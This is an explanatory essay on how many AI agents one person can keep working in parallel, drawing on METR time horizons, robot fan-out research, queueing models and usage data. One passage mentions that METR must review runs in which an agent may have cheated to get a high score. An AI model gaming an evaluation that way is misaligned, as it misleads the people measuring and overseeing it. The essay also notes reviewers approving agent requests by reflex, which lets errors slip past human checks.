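# Parallel AI Agents and the Limits of Human Attention

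## Gated agents, unattended agents and the autonomy premium

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and uses the result to pick the next one, until the agent finishes or abandons the task. One person can run several agents at once, and some run for hours with nobody watching. Their output depends partly on the model and partly on people, because many agents stop at intervals and wait for a person to respond.

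In an ordinary coding session, a programmer asks an agent to fix her online shop, which prints the wrong date on some invoices. The agent reads source files for three minutes, finds a function that ignores time zones and edits it. It then needs her permission to run the shop's tests, but she is on the phone and doesn't see and approve the request for twelve minutes. The agent runs the tests, two fail, and it repairs a second function. Five minutes after her approval, it asks to install a small software package. This time she is at the screen and answers within a minute. Four minutes later the agent reports the fix. The session took 25 minutes, and the agent worked for 12 of them.

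Each of those two requests was a gate, a point where an agent must stop until a person approves, answers or corrects it. A gated agent has one or more gates during its run. An unattended agent runs from start to finish with no person available or needed. Somebody may inspect its work afterwards, but that inspection is not a gate because it doesn't hold up the run. An agent that needs a person during its run is still gated when the office is empty. If the programmer had started the invoice job at six in the evening and gone home, her agent would have worked for three minutes and then waited for her until morning.

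Gates have different causes. The permission request came from a setting that she could have switched off in a second, though that might have been unwise. An agent may also stop because its instructions are ambiguous or because it is stuck. Preventing those stops takes clearer instructions or a more capable agent, since no setting will do it.

A fleet is a set of agents running at the same time for one person or team. An agent-hour is one hour of work by one agent, excluding time spent waiting for a person, so the invoice job used a fifth of an agent-hour. Throughput is the amount of work finished and accepted per unit of calendar time, so a fix that the programmer throws away doesn't count.

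The autonomy premium is the extra throughput of unattended agents over gated agents built on the same model. Holding the model constant separates the effect of removing the gates from the effect of a better model. If a firm replaces last year's gated agents with this year's unattended ones and its output triples, some of that gain comes from the better model and would have occurred with every gate left in place.

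### What a week's output consists of

A week's throughput is the product of four quantities:

weekly throughput = agents actually running × hours they run × work per agent-hour × share of work accepted

The number of agents running is an average that excludes time spent waiting, so four agents that each wait half the time count as two. Multiplying it by the number of hours gives agent-hours. A convenient unit for the work itself is the time a human expert would have needed to do it.

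This is an identity, true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. It is useful because anyone who credits autonomy with a gain has to say which of the four quantities rose and whether any fell. Suppose a gated fleet averages two agents at work over a 40-hour week, each agent-hour yields three expert-hours of work, and the team accepts 80% of it. Throughput is then 2 × 40 × 3 × 0.8 = 192 expert-hours. Now suppose the team removes the gates and five agents run for 100 hours, but acceptance falls to 50% because nobody is there to catch mistakes early. Throughput becomes 5 × 100 × 3 × 0.5 = 750 expert-hours. Agent-hours have risen more than sixfold, but throughput has risen a little less than fourfold because the team accepts a smaller share of the work.

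Autonomy could raise output in three ways, two of which are easy to see in the identity. Without gates, one person's answering speed no longer limits how many agents can work at once, so there can be more of them. Agents that need nobody can also work through nights and weekends, so each can work more hours.

The remaining way is longer tasks, but the identity has no term for task length, because forty one-hour tasks and one forty-hour task are the same amount of work. Length matters when the forty-hour job can't be divided into smaller tasks. An agent that can handle only an hour's worth of difficulty may then produce nothing acceptable, which lowers the work per agent-hour or the share accepted. Length also has an indirect effect, because an agent that can go further without getting stuck asks for help less often, which leaves the person free to keep another agent going. A gain in task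 length can therefore be counted as a gain in the number of agents, which makes it hard to say how much each of the three contributes to the premium.

### What a time horizon measures

Of the three, task length has by far the best-known measurement. METR, a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, keeps a running record of it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an agent completes at a stated success rate.

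The procedure starts with people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Then it gives each task to the agent six times. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline. In symbols, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

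p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

The gap between those two lengths is large. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its record in May 2026, the 50% horizon was probably at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon about three hours. The difference matters when an agent is left alone overnight, because with a given model, longer assignments mean a smaller share of work accepted. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

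The latest value comes from METR's newest evaluations of public models, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person roughly a working week. It takes the figure from the news outlet The Information and gives neither exact hours nor a success rate. The task length doubles about every 3.6 months. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only about a one-in-five chance to anything above 40, as she recalled in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). A working week is roughly 40 hours, so models reached about that length before the year ended.

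METR's time horizon trend is much more certain than any single value on it. METR's older set of tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. The November version adds much longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, but Faisal notes that the human times in it are mostly estimates. Already in the spring, according to Cotra, the reading of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary variation between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reading of 40 hours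 could mean anything from about 17 to 92.

A more serious doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. They are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR compares its human standard to a new hire or a freelancer who knows little about the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives those internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. The gap suggests that a week-long horizon on self-contained, checkable tasks is a poor guide to how long an agent can be left alone with less well-defined work, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

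Even a perfect measurement of the time horizon would leave most terms in the throughput identity unknown. The time horizon is expressed in the hours a person would need for a task. METR says it is not the length of time an agent can act on its own, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent five times as fast as an expert would finish a forty-hour task in eight hours. Anthropic has separately measured how long agents run in practice.

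A time horizon also doesn't reflect how many agents run at once. METR's evaluation of one model takes about 1,000 runs, and the fitted curve would be the same whether they ran all together or one after another, because it depends only on which runs succeeded. METR also doesn't count a batch of small tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since anyone could split them among many people or AI calls. The work best suited to a large fleet of agents therefore doesn't lengthen a time horizon, however much of it the fleet completes.

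Finally, the horizon leaves out human attention. METR (2026) notes that turning a horizon into a speed-up would require measuring how long a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output, using something like screen recordings. In METR's own evaluations, the 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but an evaluation actually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because equipment and tasks break and partly because several people have to review the runs in which an agent may have cheated to get a high score.

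### Where the premium might come from

On one view, the autonomy premium comes mainly from long tasks. The best support for this view is METR's model of a long task, debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If agents can handle only hour-long tasks, running a hundred of them or leaving them to work all weekend would help little with such debugging. If most valuable work is like this, more agents and more hours are worth having only once agents can handle long enough tasks. Much forecasting also uses task length as its measure. Naam describes influential forecasts in which AI systems will, by next year, complete tasks that would take humans years. He thinks those lengths are far too great, but he also argues in terms of task length.

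The rival view attributes the premium to parallelism and unattended hours. Plenty of work can be split up, like the thousand maths problems, and a model with a modest time horizon can do it. The bottleneck is the person approving requests, who can answer only so many and stops work in the evening. The view also draws on the definition of the premium, which compares gated and unattended agents built on the same model. Switching off permission requests does not lengthen a model's time horizon. If anything, a person who corrects a gated agent along the way can help it finish tasks that it would fail alone. On this argument, task length is common to both kinds of agent, so it cannot explain the difference in their output.

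I think a defender of long tasks would answer that this conclusion is too quick, since removing the gates affects different models differently. If a model goes wrong after ten minutes, an ungated fleet will spend the night producing work that nobody accepts, whereas most of the work will survive if the model can stay on course for a week. The model's horizon may therefore determine whether there is much of a premium, even though it is the same on both sides of the comparison.

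Much therefore depends on how far real work can be divided and how much of it people accept when nobody has steered the agents. Acceptance can fall to zero. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. At that acceptance rate, throughput would have been zero no matter how many agents ran or for how long.

Recent models make it harder to distinguish between the two views by watching how people use them. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an account of early access to the model by a publication for AI engineers. It reports that the model directs subagents, which are agents it starts and checks itself, and that it stays coherent over billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in a single thread. The testers used more than 20 billion tokens, a total that could have come from one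 very long task or from many short ones run in parallel.

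## How many gated agents one person can keep running

When a person answers a gated agent, it works for a while and then stops again. The average length of that stretch is the run time, R. The average time the person spends on one request, including finding it and recalling what it is about, is the interaction time, I. If R is ten minutes and I is two, a programmer who did nothing but answer requests could answer 30 an hour. Each answer would start ten minutes of work, so an hour of answering would produce 300 minutes of work, or five agent-hours. On average, no more than R/I = 5 of her agents can be working at once, however many she has opened, and together they can work at most 200 agent-hours in a 40-hour week.

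This ceiling follows from simple arithmetic and holds however irregular the requests are. It leaves open what determines R and I, and how close a fleet of a given size comes to the ceiling. Robotics researchers studied the first question about twenty years ago because they wanted one person to control several robots. Engineers had encountered the second earlier, in factories where broken machines stood idle until a repairman could get to them.

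### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines or agents one person can keep effectively at work. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from how long a robot can do without its user. A neglected robot becomes less effective as it drifts off course or runs into things, and its neglect time (NT) is how long it stays above some acceptable minimum. With an interaction time of IT, one robot takes up a fraction IT/(IT + NT) of the user's attention. Fan-out is the reciprocal of that fraction:

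fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

If a robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs its user for two, it takes a sixth of her attention, so she can manage six such robots. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reached the same formula by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. Here, five two-minute interactions fit into the ten minutes, so the user can look after five robots besides the one she has just left.

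Neglect time depends on the robot's autonomy and on how much decline in performance the user will tolerate. In a simulation with 40 students, Crandall and colleagues found that a robot following a list of waypoints performed at about 40% of its capacity after 30 seconds of neglect. Robots that needed a joystick, or a new instruction at every junction, had dropped to zero or nearly zero. A user who insists on better performance has to return sooner and so can manage fewer robots.

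Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, put a different quantity on top:

fan-out = AT / IT

Activity time (AT) is how long a robot makes effective progress after a command, before it stops or the user gives it another. It differs from neglect time (NT) because a robot can be active while its user is watching it, for example because she doesn't trust its sense of distance. Olsen and Wood relate the two by AT = O × IT + NT, where IT is the interaction time and O is the share of it during which the robot is also working. A car moves nearly all the time its driver is steering, so O is close to one, but its neglect time is so short that one person can't drive two cars at once. A factory robot does nothing while an engineer sets it up (O = 0) and then runs for months.

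This relation also explains why only one formula has a "+ 1". If O is one, AT/IT equals NT/IT + 1, and if O is zero, it equals NT/IT. A gated agent does no work while a person reads its request, so O is zero and Olsen and Wood's formula gives R/I, or five. The other formula gives six because it also counts the agent the person is dealing with.

### What interaction time consists of

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts. The user looks over all the robots and selects one that needs help, recalls its goals and problems, works out what it should do, and gives the command. For the programmer with the invoice agent, this meant noticing that it had stopped, remembering that it had just edited a date function, judging whether the shop's tests were safe to run, and pressing a key. Pressing the key took only a second, and giving the command was also a minor part of interaction time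 for users controlling several robots.

Selecting a robot and recalling its situation both take longer as the fleet grows. Olsen and Goodrich estimate that the time to find a robot that needs help grows somewhere between logarithmically and linearly with fan-out, and that finding the best one may take longer still. Robots in a larger fleet are also in more varied situations, so the user has more to recall at each switch. Olsen and Goodrich think recalling context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are.

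Software could choose which robot the user attends to next, but each method has a drawback. If it presents every robot in turn, the user spends time on robots that are doing fine. If it ranks them by need, it may keep sending her to one with a broken wheel that she ought to abandon. She may also need longer to understand why she is being shown a particular robot when software made the choice.

Run time and interaction time also depend on each other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes orders written in formal logic and can then act alone for a long time. Writing the orders could take so much effort that the user would be worse off than with a less capable robot. Detailed instructions to an AI agent involve the same tradeoff, because writing them leaves a person less time for her other agents.

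### What happened when people steered robots

Olsen and Wood tested their formula in a simulated maze, where users searched for hidden targets by dragging each robot's goal around the screen. A "simple" robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot bounced off obstacles as long as it could still get closer to its goal. A "plan" robot detected the obstacles around it and found a path past them. Some of the early paid subjects didn't try very hard, so Olsen and Wood turned the trials into races with cash prizes. Each race had 18 robots and 10 targets. They ran one competition with an obstacle density of 35% and another at 22%.

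| Robot | Obstacle density | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

Fan-out here is the average number of robots in motion. Olsen and Wood couldn't time interactions directly, because most of an interaction takes place in the user's head. Instead they divided activity time by fan-out and called the result interaction effort, a number without units. All three robots had the same controls, so if the formula is right, the effort should be the same for each. The differences in effort were not statistically significant at either density, although the best robots allowed a fan-out several times that of the worst.

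The formula worked less well when fan-out was close to one. In another competition, the maze didn't fit on the screen, so users had to scroll. Effort rose by about a quarter for the bounce and plan robots but by 46% for the simple ones, whose fan-out was only 1.12. Users with barely one robot moving spent their time entering commands and planned little, so their interactions differed from those of users with more robots moving.

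The ground the fleet covered grew much more slowly than the robots' speed, because a faster robot reaches the next obstacle sooner, which shortens its activity time. When Olsen and Wood raised the speed of the bounce robots from 3 to 15, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62. Speed multiplied by fan-out, a rough measure of the ground the whole fleet covers, rose only about 1.8 times. With the simple robots, tripling the speed raised this measure by about 5%. At the highest speed, the simple robots' fan-out was 0.89, so users couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

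AI agents should behave the same way. An agent that works twice as fast reaches its next gate in half the time, so R falls from ten minutes to five and the ceiling from five agents to two and a half. Total output at the ceiling doesn't change. It can rise only if the agent gets more done between requests or the person answers faster. Danjou, a chief executive with between five and twenty agents at work on a busy day, concludes in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck* that a faster agent only reaches its next request sooner. Danjou can manage about half a dozen on a good day. Each finishes in a couple of minutes, so keeping six of them from waiting would take an answer roughly every 24 seconds. Danjou admits to approving sales emails without really reading them.

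As a user gets more robots, the amount the team achieves should rise and then level off once her attention is used up. Olsen and Wood call this the fan-out plateau. Robots added past the plateau contribute nothing, and may do harm if they still demand attention. Measuring the plateau directly would have taken many runs at every fleet size, so Olsen and Wood gave each user far more robots than anyone could handle and counted those in motion.

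A task can also have too little work for all the robots a user could manage, which Olsen and Wood call task saturation. Two targets, for example, need at most two robots. Crowding has a similar effect. When all the robots started in one corner of the maze, they got in each other's way, and Olsen and Wood had to spread them around the edge. A low fan-out may therefore mean only that there was too little work to divide. Similarly, a programmer might run only three agents because her project has only three jobs that don't interfere with one another.

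Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements on single robots predict how a team will perform. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people, used them to predict how long a team of three robots would need to reach nine goals, and then had 24 other people do the task. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had stationed the robots in different regions and ignored any that had no goal nearby, since any robot could collect any goal. Fan-out formulas assume that each machine has its own job, so people who can shift work between machines may do better than the formulas predict.

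### Unnoticed requests and misplaced trust

People usually do worse than the formulas suggest. Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, point out that the underlying model assumes ideal conditions, leaving out the time a machine spends waiting for someone to attend to it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, measured those waits while 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences.

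A drone that needed help waited, on average, 81.5 seconds while its operator worked out what to do and told it. When the operator was busy with another drone, it waited in a queue for an average of 35.0 seconds. By far the longest wait, 263.7 seconds on average, came when the operator had not realised that the drone needed anything. Cummings and Mitchell call this a loss of situation awareness. It made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. They count the first of these waits as part of interaction time and add the other two to the formula as WT:

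fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With the waits included, estimated capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired on their own unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Cummings and Mitchell attribute that drop to lost situation awareness alone. More help from the software wasn't always better, because operators whose software recommended schedule changes became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected drones that needed them.

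These percentages are rough because only three people used each version of the software and the waits varied enormously. Every operator had four drones, so Cummings and Mitchell also had to calculate the capacities without testing larger or smaller fleets. An AI agent can send a notification when it stops, which should make unnoticed waits shorter, but the person may not see it, as with the programmer who was on the phone for twelve minutes.

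Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first tried giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it could keep going alone. Users actually left robots alone for much less time, because they saw trouble coming and redirected a robot before it got stuck, or didn't trust it with a distant goal and gave it a nearer one.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a revised model. It splits neglect time into the time a robot can operate by itself and the time its user estimates that it can. The first sets an upper bound, called potential fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that bound as the gap between the two times grows. In their study, both of the usual formulas overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the improvement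 on a different task.

A user can underestimate or overestimate how long an agent can work unattended. If it could work for 30 minutes but she checks on it every ten, she gives it three times the attention it needs. If she expects it to last 30 minutes and it stops after ten, it sits idle for twenty. A more capable model therefore raises fan-out only as far as users learn how long they can leave it alone. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, draws a similar conclusion from three experiments. Perkins adds that commanding robots in groups allows larger teams, but the operator sees less of each robot and has less control over it.

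### The machine repair model

Fan-out gives the largest useful fleet, but a person with five agents also needs to know how many will be working at a given moment. Queueing theory gives this number through what Jaiswal (1966) calls a finite-source model, in which a fixed group of units return to the group after each service. In its simplest application, machines break down at random and wait for a repairman. Sztrik (2001) sets out the standard version in *Finite-Source Queueing Systems and their Applications*. Here, the machines are gated agents and the repairman is the person who answers them.

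Let N be the number of agents and r = I/R. Write p(k) for the share of time during which exactly k agents have stopped, whether they are queueing or the person is dealing with them. When k have stopped, N − k are running, and each stops on average once every R minutes, so the number stopped goes up by one at a rate of (N − k)/R. The person clears one request every I minutes, so it goes down by one at a rate of 1/I. In the long run these movements balance, which gives

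p(k+1) = (N − k) × r × p(k)

All the shares add up to one. It follows that p(0), the share of time when no agent has stopped, is 1/G(N), where G(N) = 1 + Nr + N(N−1)r² + … + N!rᴺ. The quickest way to calculate G is one agent at a time:

G(0) = 1 and G(N) = 1 + N × r × G(N−1)

The person has nothing to do only when no agent has stopped. Her utilisation, the share of her time spent serving requests, is therefore 1 − 1/G(N). She completes utilisation/I requests a minute, and each releases R minutes of work, so

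agents running = utilisation / r

For R = 10 minutes and I = 2 minutes, r is 0.2. Then G(1) = 1.2, G(2) = 1 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.48 and G(3) = 1 + 0.6 × 1.48 = 1.888. With three agents, she is busy 1 − 1/1.888 = 47% of the time, and an average of 0.47/0.2 = 2.35 agents are running.

| Agents open | Person's utilisation | Agents running | Average wait before she turns to a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0.83 | none |
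| 3 | 47% | 2.35 | 0.8 minutes |
| 5 | 72% | 3.58 | 2.0 minutes |
| 8 | 93% | 4.65 | 5.2 minutes |
| 10 | 98% | 4.91 | 8.4 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | 5.00 | 28 minutes |

As more agents are opened, the average number running approaches the earlier ceiling of R/I = 5 slowly. With five agents open, an average of 1.42 are not working, and about half of those are waiting while the person deals with another agent. Going from five to eight agents adds about one running agent. Going from ten to twenty adds less than a tenth of a running agent, and each request then waits nearly half an hour.

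Doubling R to 20 minutes raises the ceiling to ten running agents, but a small fleet gains little. With three agents, the average number running rises from 2.35 to 2.68. With five it rises from 3.58 to 4.36, and with ten from 4.91 to 7.85. Halving I to one minute instead gives the same numbers, because they depend only on the ratio of R to I. The number of requests does change. With five agents, the person answers about 13 an hour with the longer run time and about 26 with the shorter interaction time.

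If a person takes two minutes to answer each request, a hundred agents can keep running at once only if each works for 200 minutes between requests. The person would then have to catch up on more than three hours of an agent's work before each answer, and two minutes would probably not be enough.

So far I has been fixed at two minutes for any fleet size, contrary to what Olsen and Goodrich expect. If an interaction instead takes one minute plus 12 seconds for each open agent, it lasts two minutes with five agents and three minutes with ten. The number running then peaks at 3.87 with seven agents open and falls to 3.33 with ten and 2.0 with twenty. The 12 seconds are invented for illustration, but any steady growth in I reduces the number running once the person is fully occupied, so beyond that point she gets more done by closing some agents.

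The model can also include the time before she notices a request. If this averages three minutes per request, and she serves other agents in the meantime, the number running out of five drops from 3.58 to 3.03. With the same three minutes, Cummings and Mitchell's formula halves capacity, from six to three. The drop is larger because the formula counts the unnoticed minutes as time that takes up the operator's attention. That suits their experiment, which recorded lost awareness only when the operator was doing nothing else. The smaller loss is more realistic for someone who is busy with other agents.

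### How far the assumptions hold

In the standard model, run times and interaction times follow an exponential distribution. Short times are common and long ones rare, and an agent that has run for nine minutes is no more likely to stop in the next minute than one that has just started. Real agents surely depart from this, but the effect is fairly small. For five machines at r = 0.2, Sztrik calculates a utilisation of 0.715 with exponential interaction times, which matches the table above. The utilisation is 0.750 if every interaction takes equally long and 0.697 if the times are very uneven, so between 3.48 and 3.75 agents are running on average.

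Sztrik (1985) allowed run times any distribution and found the solution similar in most important respects. Queueing disappears only if run times and interaction times are both regular. Five agents that always ran for exactly ten minutes and then needed exactly two minutes of interaction would stop queueing after the first round, and 4.17 would be running on average. With six such agents, the average would reach the ceiling of five.

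Agents may also stop for the same reason, which is a more serious departure from the model. If the test server fails, all five stop together, and the last waits eight minutes for an answer even if the person starts at once. The model treats stops as independent, so it underestimates how often this happens.

Agents also differ in how much attention they need. Crandall and colleagues call a team of unequal robots feasible if each robot's neglect time is long enough for the user to interact with all the others. Suppose four agents run for 30 minutes between requests and a fifth runs for five, and each request takes the user two minutes. The team fails the test because the user needs eight minutes for the other four agents and the fifth runs for only five. Yet the five agents would occupy only about 54% of the user's time if none ever had to queue. The test is sensible for a drone that might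 crash, but it is too strict for coding agents, which can wait three minutes without harm.

In the example, the one demanding agent takes up 29% of the person's time, more than the other four combined (25%). Danjou makes a similar distinction between long mechanical jobs, which need almost no attention, and design work, where every couple of minutes someone has to make a choice that only a person can make. An average R for such a mixed group doesn't show which agents take the most attention, and handing off one demanding job may free more attention than closing several easy ones.

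Some agents can keep working while they wait for an answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe an agent building a daily sales report that needs to know which time zone defines a business day. In their model, an agent can ask the person and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also search old records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer there. The chance of success falls with each failed search. If there is a 50% chance that the answer is on file, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success. If that fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance.

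Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, since the person may answer before that work runs out. They also prove that no ranking computed for each agent separately can determine which question the person should take first, because the best choice depends on everything else that is waiting. Their method is based on how pairs of tasks delay each other. They tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, using a measure that combines delays, searches and interruptions. On average, it came within 0.07% of the best possible result and beat three common rules by 18% to 31%. Because the measure combines these effects, the percentages can't be converted into a number of agents one person can keep running.

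Asking early brings a fleet closer to its ceiling but doesn't raise it, because each answer still allows only ten minutes of work and takes two minutes to give. An agent that asks five minutes before it runs out of other work can keep working through a four-minute delay. A successful search raises the ceiling because the agent then gets further on each answer.

The estimates so far are for a person who does nothing but answer agents' requests. If the programmer spends half her day in meetings and writing her own code, she can answer half as many requests, and the number of agents she can keep running falls from five to two and a half. Her other work suffers too. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that does some tasks by hand and others with AI help that a person must review, and finds that AI can reduce the average human time per task while lengthening the average wait across the whole workflow.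 Waits in a queue depend on how much job times vary as well as on their average, so a few AI drafts that need long repairs can delay everything behind them.

By the same model, two people who share ten agents keep 7.60 running on average, compared with 7.15 in total if each looks after five, because neither sits idle while the other has a queue. Sztrik notes that this benefit of pooling is well known for machine operators. With AI agents, it would shrink or vanish if each person took longer to handle requests from work the other had started.

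Finally, the model doesn't include fatigue from working at full capacity for long periods. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse, and a simulation in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, suggests that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. In the worked example, five agents take up 72% of the programmer's time. Four take up 60%, with three of them running, so four is probably a better estimate of how many she can sustain than the ceiling of five.

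A tired person may also stop reading requests properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests make reviewers less careful until they respond by reflex. If the programmer starts approving everything after 12 seconds, I falls to a tenth of its previous value and the ceiling rises from five agents to fifty. This looks like an improvement because the formula leaves out the mistakes she no longer catches.

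## How many machines people supervise in practice

Developers who run coding agents in parallel usually run about three at once. Most people who use coding agents still run only one at a time, while the heaviest users at OpenAI accumulate about 71 hours of agent running time in a single day. These figures differ partly because they measure different things. An agent can be open without running, and a peak of five agents may last only half a minute.

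### What developers report

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers in Microsoft's research organisation in June 2026. Eight usually worked with three sessions at once, and most used between two and four. The most sessions each developer had ever run at once ranged from three to eight. One also described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. Agents may finish such jobs without asking anything, so the 20 sessions may not have needed much more attention than three ordinary ones.

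These users were chosen because they had often run more than two sessions at once, but they estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time on parallel sessions and 49% on a single one. They typically opened another session because they were waiting for the first, and the fan-out formula measures this spare time. One developer running five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which suggests utilisation close to 100%.

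All 14 found the supervision demanding. They regularly came back to a session to find it had been waiting for an answer, much like the drones in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Ten had arranged their screens to keep every session visible, but they still missed updates when absorbed in one session.

The amount of separable work also limited how many agents they could run. Eleven of the 14 split up their code or tasks so that no two agents would touch the same part. One had tried running overlapping jobs in the same project and spent longer reconciling the results than doing the jobs in sequence would have taken.

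Two software engineers give similar accounts of their own practice. *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (Willison, October 2025) describes running several agents, often with approvals switched off, while reviewing only one significant change at a time. Willison gave the other agents jobs that needed little review, such as finding out how part of a program works or clearing up a warning message. *Your parallel Agent limit* (Osmani, April 2026) puts the limit for a typical session at three to four agents and relays Willison's remark that running four agents wears a person out by 11 a.m.

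Osmani plans a two-hour session with three agents so that each agent's output can be reviewed in half an hour. If the reviewing happens during the session, it takes up 75% of the time, and reviewing a fourth agent's output would fill the rest. Osmani has found that three agents produce more usable code than six half-supervised ones, although six look more productive. In June, Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reported that a growing number of heavy users complain of fatigue. None of this was measured, and people who write about their limits may not be typical.

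### What usage records show

Usage records cover far more people. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's tool for running agents. For each user, they counted the most agents working at once during one week in June, treating separate threads as simultaneous if they overlapped by more than 30 seconds. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds a figure for the company's research staff in August.

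| Group | What the figure counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Codex users on personal accounts (Johnston and colleagues) | Share who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% |
| Codex users in other organisations | The same | 67.4% |
| OpenAI employees | The same | 10.7% |
| OpenAI employees | Share who ran five or more at once at some point | 28.6% |
| Median OpenAI employee | Total running time on June 11 | 2.5 hours |
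| OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile | Total running time on an average day | about 71 hours |
| OpenAI research staff (OpenAI) | Agent-workdays per human workday, mid-August | 3.1 |

Outside OpenAI, most people who ran agents in parallel never ran more than two at once. These peaks don't measure how many agents people could supervise. Someone who never opens a second agent, for example, may have had only one job to hand over. OpenAI's employees have no usage limits and share advice about what the agents can do. Johnston and colleagues attribute the differences between groups largely to such conditions, along with access to files, management expectations and ways of reviewing work. A better model alone would not remove most of these obstacles.

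People can also have several agents running at once at their peak but little total running time. Nearly nine in ten OpenAI employees had at least two agents working at once at some point during the week, yet the median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours in a day, an average of about a third of an agent at a time over an eight-hour day.

The 71 hours at the 99th percentile equal almost nine agents running throughout an eight-hour day, or about three around the clock. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) gives a more cautious figure of over 60 hours for the same group. Both figures probably overstate agent-hours, because Johnston and colleagues removed only gaps longer than 30 minutes. An agent that waited ten minutes for an answer could still count as active.

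The figure for the research staff is an average over everyone. Each day of human work came with 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent work, or about 25 hours, which is equivalent to every researcher having one agent running day and night. Before June, agents worked fewer hours in total than people did. But use is very uneven. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI also reports that more researchers now run four or more agents at once, but that count includes subagents, so a person with one agent that directs five others may have only one to answer.

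Data from GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, are better evidence of how much agent work awaits a decision than of how many agents one person supervises. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code, that agents submitted to 2,807 projects. Of these requests, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. But an open pull request is usually work that an agent has finished and a person hasn't yet accepted or rejected, so two requests can overlap for a week even if the agents ran for only ten minutes each on different days. The count is also per project, so the agents may have worked for different people.

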